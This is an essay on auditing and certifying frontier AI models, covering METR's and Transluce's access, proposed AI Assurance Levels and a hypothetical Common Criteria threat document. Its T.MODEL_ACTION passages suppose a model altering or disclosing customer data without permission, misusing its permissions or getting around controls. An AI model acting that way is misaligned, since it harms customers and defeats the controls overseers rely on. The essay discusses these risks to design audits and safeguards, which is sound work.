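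OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

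Gyges (2026) made a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing before the access began that METR was neither independent nor large enough, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

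METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it does not simply approve what the company writes. However, METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, and Anthropic can end its access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have government authority. Common Criteria laboratories also depend on their customers, although a certification body oversees them.

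### A proposal for graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is the most developed proposal for turning such arrangements into a system. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and the other contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations have experience with the problem, but they also have a stake in the proposal because they might do the audits.

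In an audit in this sense, the auditor uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and also compares the developer's systems and practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. This comparison can help find missing threats, because a developer could prove every claim it made and still leave out a danger that other companies address.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm before release and a sound component may belong to an unsafe system. These categories are too broad to serve as a threat list, because an auditor who finds that a developer has considered misuse still has to ask who might misuse the model, what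 harm they could cause and how.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company's risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced, and says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

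| | Common Criteria EAL | Proposed AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One product in a stated version | A system at the lower levels, the whole company at the higher ones |
| What rises with the level | Evidence and scrutiny | Access, breadth and independence from the company's word |
| Possible adversary | Someone who attacks the product | A company that deceives its auditor |
| Source of the threats | Security Target or Protection Profile | Four broad categories, plus the company's claims and outside standards |
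| When a result lapses | On a fixed date, unless someone extends it | When a key assumption stops being true |

A higher EAL makes an evaluation deeper, while a higher AAL makes it both deeper and broader. A higher AAL should therefore make it harder for a company to pass by having only a narrow part of its work examined, as vendors did under the US scheme. But an AAL combines depth and breadth in one number, and readers may want to know them separately. For example, METR's November assessment had deep access to Anthropic's data but covered only one risk, so it has features of AAL-2 but lacks the breadth.

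The scales also differ in whether they account for developers who deceive their evaluators. No EAL is defined by how well evaluators would detect such deception. In AI, much of the important evidence, such as training records and logs of internal use, exists only inside the company, so an auditor needs some way to tell whether the company has left anything out.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to include their assumptions and to expire automatically if any of those assumptions stops holding. Slow-changing matters, such as governance, would get periodic reviews, with another after a new release or serious incident. This might avoid the choice between certified and patched software, but only if somebody can detect that an assumption has failed.

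### Objections to mandatory audits

One objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. METR is reviewing Anthropic with six people and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. If a law required an audit before every release, companies would have to wait for the same few teams or hire less experienced ones. Brundage and colleagues recognize the problem. They propose accreditation and a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accountants of US public companies, but neither would produce many experts quickly.

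There is also no agreement yet on what counts as a pass. METR and Anthropic had the same evidence on research acceleration, and both remained unsure how to interpret it. If the law required METR to give a pass or a fail, the result would hide that uncertainty. A fixed list of checks would be easier to enforce, but the proposal warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the technology. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

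Audits also require companies to show outsiders their most valuable secrets, and the cost would be hardest on smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors and security testers already handle confidential material under strict terms. Secrecy is therefore more a reason to design access carefully than to refuse it. The burden on small firms is easier to avoid, because a law can be limited to the largest developers, as SB 53 is.

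In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, the same complaint that the US scheme made about assurance levels.

The eight recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* rely on government purchasing rules, clearer insurance cover and legal protection for good-faith auditors, rather than a general legal duty to have an audit. Purchasing rules can come close to a mandate, as they did for US national security systems, but an AI developer with enough private customers could still refuse an audit.

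## Drafting and certifying a threat document for an AI model

AI developers do not write their threats in the Common Criteria's format, so it is unclear how well that format would suit them. The hypothetical example below, a short security problem definition (SPD) for an AI model, helps to show how well it fits. It does not come from any company or standard.

### A hypothetical security problem

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose model through an online interface. Customers send requests, and the model answers or acts through tools they have connected, such as a calendar or a database. The product boundary includes one release of the model, its standing instructions, the filters that check requests and answers, and the software that manages accounts and tools. The data center, the company's staff and the customers' own software are outside it.

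| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| T.MISUSE | An outsider with an ordinary account may use the model's answers to cause serious harm to members of the public. |
| T.WEIGHT_THEFT | An outsider with the resources of a criminal group may copy the model's weights from the computers that run the service. |
| T.MODEL_ACTION | The model may use a connected tool to alter or disclose a customer's data without the customer's permission. |
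| P.TOOL_RECORDS | The service will record every action that the model takes through a connected tool. |
| A.STAFF | Employees who can change the model or its safeguards follow the company's procedures and have no malicious intent. |
| A.DATA_CENTER | Only authorized people can reach the computers that run the model. |
| A.CUSTOMER_TOOLS | Customers connect only the tools that the model needs for its task. |

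The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. All seven entries would probably pass the evaluators' four checks.

### Where the format fits and where it strains

Theft of the weights fits the format best because it resembles the theft of any valuable file, and the standard already has templates for access control, authentication and audit records. But the company probably keeps other copies of the weights on research computers outside the boundary, and a thief could take one of those without defeating any protection the laboratory evaluated.

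The asset in T.MISUSE is the public. The Common Criteria relies on the owner of the assets to notice missing threats, but the people misuse would harm may not be customers and are unlikely to read the document. Someone else, perhaps a regulator, would have to check the document for them.

The author would also have to write a new functional requirement for T.MISUSE, and evaluators would expect it to be measurable. "The service refuses dangerous requests" leaves too much to judgment, so the author might instead write "The service refuses at least 99% of the requests in a stated test set." Evaluators would then not count a dangerous request that got through within the permitted 1% as a vulnerability, however bad the result, because it would not violate the requirement.

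T.MODEL_ACTION is unusual because the threat agent is part of the product. The format allows this in principle, since an agent may be a computer process. But the points table for rating attacks is little help when the model already has access and its skill at getting around controls may be unknown. The author also can't assume that the model will behave well, because the Common Criteria don't allow assumptions about the product itself.

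Customers normally run a certified product themselves and have to make its assumptions true. Here the developer runs the service, so A.STAFF and A.DATA_CENTER are assumptions about the developer's own employees and the premises it has chosen. Customers can't check either assumption, and under the usual rules the evaluators wouldn't test them.

AI developers often have to test a model to find out what it can do, whereas the developers of an ordinary product know because they designed each function. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the opaque workings and open-ended uses of frontier AI systems make it particularly difficult to predict whether and how they will cause harm. If someone discovers an unexpected ability after the evaluation, the broad wording of T.MISUSE still covers it, but the test set may not. The author therefore needs capability test results before settling the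 threats, and must revise the threats when new tests reveal other abilities.

### Attempts to apply the Common Criteria to AI

No general-purpose model appears to have a Common Criteria certificate, and the standards that would support one are at an early stage. The working group that maintains the ISO text of the criteria began a preliminary project on AI in April 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026). That project has led to two planned standards.

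One of them, ISO/IEC 26160, will add notes on AI to the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' work units. ISO says it also considers a new class of functional requirements for AI, which might eventually include a template for threats like T.MISUSE. In its *WG3 Recommendation* (2026), the working group asked the editors for a first working draft by 12 June 2026.

The other, ISO/IEC 25959, will provide an attack potential table for systems based on deep learning. In March 2026 the working group described it as mainly for image recognition, as in video surveillance or autonomous driving. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk by one of the editors, says ISO/IEC 25959 will also cover large language models and AI agents. The editors are still developing attack scenarios and may later test their ratings on a sample product. Until they do, there is little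 evidence on whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

The working group is also studying whether AI and cloud services fit the concept of a target of evaluation, which it describes as based on an IT product on the customer's premises. It may redefine the term. A new definition could help with assumptions such as A.STAFF, where the developer also controls the product's surroundings.

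Another difficulty is that a language model may answer the same request differently each time. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) argues that Common Criteria evaluation assumes a given input produces a predictable, repeatable output. The speakers eventually want packages of requirements that set limits on a model's variable outputs. For now, at EAL2, they suggest treating the model as a component that performs no security function and isolating it behind ordinary, predictable software that the laboratory can test.

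This would work fairly well for T.MODEL_ACTION. A small program could compare each action the model attempts with a list of what the customer has allowed, and block the rest. It would not stop the model from misusing a permission it has, for example by entering a false figure in a database it is allowed to edit. It would help even less with T.MISUSE, because a simple program can't reliably judge whether an answer is dangerous. A buyer might also read the certificate as covering the model, even though the laboratory mainly examined the software around it.

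At least one group has written a Protection Profile for AI. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) describes a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. Evaluators would apply conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to AI-specific assets, whereas current practice concentrates on exploiting the model itself. ICCC also scheduled a talk on a proposal from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the company Serma Safety & Security for evaluating products that integrate AI.

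The modular profile takes its assets from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies. The draft supports the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It covers poisoned training data, tampered components, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models. It also has clauses on acceptance criteria for tests and on how to identify threats, a step the Common Criteria leaves out.

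The draft would cover only part of the hypothetical SPD, because it concerns attacks by unauthorized third parties. It covers an outsider who words a request so that the model departs from its intended use, and one who reconstructs the model from its answers. But breaking into a server to copy the weights probably counts as conventional cybersecurity, which the draft leaves to other standards. Harm that a model caused without an attacker would apparently be out of scope too.

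### Who writes the threats and who looks for gaps

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) sorts recurring failures in Common Criteria evaluations by stage, from scoping the Security Target to configuration changes after certification, and finds that AI-enabled systems pose open problems. A body that certified AI threat documents would have to make several choices that have caused trouble in the Common Criteria.

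One question is who should write the threat list. The developer knows the model best, but vendors that set their own claims under the US scheme often had only a narrow part of a product evaluated. A list shared by all developers would make such narrow evaluations harder and let buyers compare models.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) discusses a similar idea, a standard taxonomy of the capabilities that come before dangerous ones. Opponents say that researchers don't understand capabilities well enough to make such a list accurate or complete, and that a joint effort would do no better than some companies have done alone. The list would also need frequent updates, while formal standardization often takes years. In response, the paper suggests that companies could first agree among themselves, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and standards bodies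 could build on the result later. This would be quicker, but the companies under evaluation would write the first version. If developers could extend a shared minimum, as they can under strict conformance, a company could at least add a new threat without waiting for everyone else.

The certifier must also decide whether reviewers should search for missing threats, a step that Common Criteria evaluations lack. Two papers give good reason to require it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many frameworks focus mostly on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, although regulators increasingly emphasize other sources of risk, such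 as its configuration and context.

The objection is that no search can prove a list of threats complete. Two teams of reviewers would find different gaps, so the verdict would depend on which team a developer got. The certifier could reduce this problem by judging the search instead of the list. The developer would have to use a recognized method, such as hazard identification (HAZID), a form of structured brainstorming, and keep a record of the threats it rejected. Reviewers would draw up their own list before reading the developer's, and publish any threats they thought were missing. They would probably notice that the hypothetical SPD omits an employee who steals the weights because A.STAFF assumes no such employee exists.

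### Assumptions, configuration and expiry

The certificate for Windows 2000 relied on conditions that many buyers could not meet, so the certifier has to decide which assumptions to test. Laboratories can't inspect every customer's site, but they can test A.STAFF and A.DATA_CENTER, because the developer can give evaluators access to its staff and data center. A.CUSTOMER_TOOLS is harder to test, since it depends on every customer, and inspecting their connections could expose private data. The developer could instead report how many connected tools the model never uses. A high number would make the assumption look doubtful, and the service might have to restrict the tools itself. Testing every assumption would turn the evaluation of one product into an audit of the company, so a certifier with limited time should start with the assumptions whose failure would do the most damage.

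The configuration in use may also differ from the evaluated one, much as the Minerva card ran a certified library's unprotected functions. An AI service has even more settings that matter. CEN-CENELEC defines its configuration as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence the model's behavior, and a company can change some of these in minutes.

Evaluators could take a digital fingerprint of the weights and settings, then compare it with the running service at random times. This would catch every change, even a corrected spelling mistake in the model's instructions. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring of the service's behavior and of changes to its configuration. Behavior tests wouldn't flag harmless edits, but they may miss a dangerous response that appears once in a million requests. A changed fingerprint could trigger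 these tests, and a person could review any change to the weights or filters.

Secrecy is another problem. Confidential reports kept outsiders from learning how evaluators had missed EUCLEAK, but publishing everything about an AI model would be dangerous, since some test results would show people how to get around its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest summaries or redacted reports for the public, and full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. The threat document needs much less protection, because the seven entries in the example name agents, assets and conditions without explaining how to cause harm. A certifier could therefore require the developer to publish the whole list and allow redactions only in the test methods and results.

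The expiry rule may be the hardest to write, because customers should not have to choose between a certified version and a patched one. According to one ICCC abstract, updates are the main problem for companies that want to use EU certificates to show legal compliance, especially for cloud products. AI makes this worse because, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out, retraining on new data can change how a system behaves.

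A certifier could name the events that end a certificate's validity, such as new weights, a new type of tool, the removal of a filter or a capability score above a stated limit. The certificate would then not lapse with every change, and the developer, who would be tempted to call every change minor, would not decide which ones were important. At least one event should concern the outside world, because a published trick for getting past the filters makes T.MISUSE easier even if the product stays the same.

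### Safety cases as an alternative

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its author has to justify the list of hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that safety assurance depends on identifying hazards, and that this work continues throughout a system's life. The developer in the example would have to argue that its three threats were enough, and a reviewer could reject the argument for ignoring dishonest employees. Anthropic accepted a similar burden when it claimed in its risk report that its threat modeling was sufficient.

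*Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for frontier AI. Work on safety cases for alignment has concentrated on catastrophic misalignment and related dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, while traditional safety engineering also covers physical, environmental and some psychological harm. If regulators evaluated safety cases, someone would still have to decide which of these hazards to include, as Protection Profile writers do.

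Supporters value safety cases for their flexibility. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that flexibility is important while capabilities, safeguards and scientific understanding are changing quickly. It says developers can already write rudimentary safety cases from their existing frameworks, but safety cases for future systems will probably require significant research breakthroughs. Developers can also write a safety case before a catalogue of functional requirements exists.

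Safety cases are flexible, which makes them hard for buyers to compare. Without a shared profile, two companies may organize their arguments in completely different ways. A skilled writer may also make weak evidence sound convincing.

The two formats could be combined. A document like the hypothetical SPD would state the threats and assumptions in a fixed form, and a safety case would justify the choice of threats and give evidence for the assumptions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the 2025 paper on hazard analysis, could provide some of that justification. It examines how the people and technical controls in a system might act, or fail to act, in ways that lead to harm. Reviewers could then see how the developer identified each threat, though they would still have to judge whether the developer had understood the system correctly.

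### The case for waiting

Critics can argue that any certificate would be premature. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* reported in 2025 that the international standards organizations had not yet fully established a certification process for AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that certification needs concrete, measurable standards because certification bodies otherwise have no objective criteria.

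Europe has begun to fill this gap. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026. High-risk systems that meet such a harmonized standard are presumed to satisfy the corresponding parts of the AI Act. But EN 18286 concerns how a company manages quality, and a company that manages quality well can still overlook a threat.

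*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) replies that certification could build on the test results, monitoring logs, incident records and governance documents that leading developers already produce. It also cites a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot program for independent organizations to assess whether AI systems meet safety objectives set by the state. The paper concedes that certification may change little if buyers don't care about it.

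This reply shows that there is evidence to examine, but not what result should count as a pass. In the hypothetical SPD, the answer depends on the threat. A laboratory could now evaluate the protection of the weights, using existing requirements and a visit to the data center, and could also test the software that limits the model's tools. For misuse, it could report how often the filters failed, but there is no agreed failure rate above which the product should be refused a certificate. A single certificate would hide these differences, so a certifier starting today should give a separate verdict for each threat and write "not assessed" where no accepted test exists.
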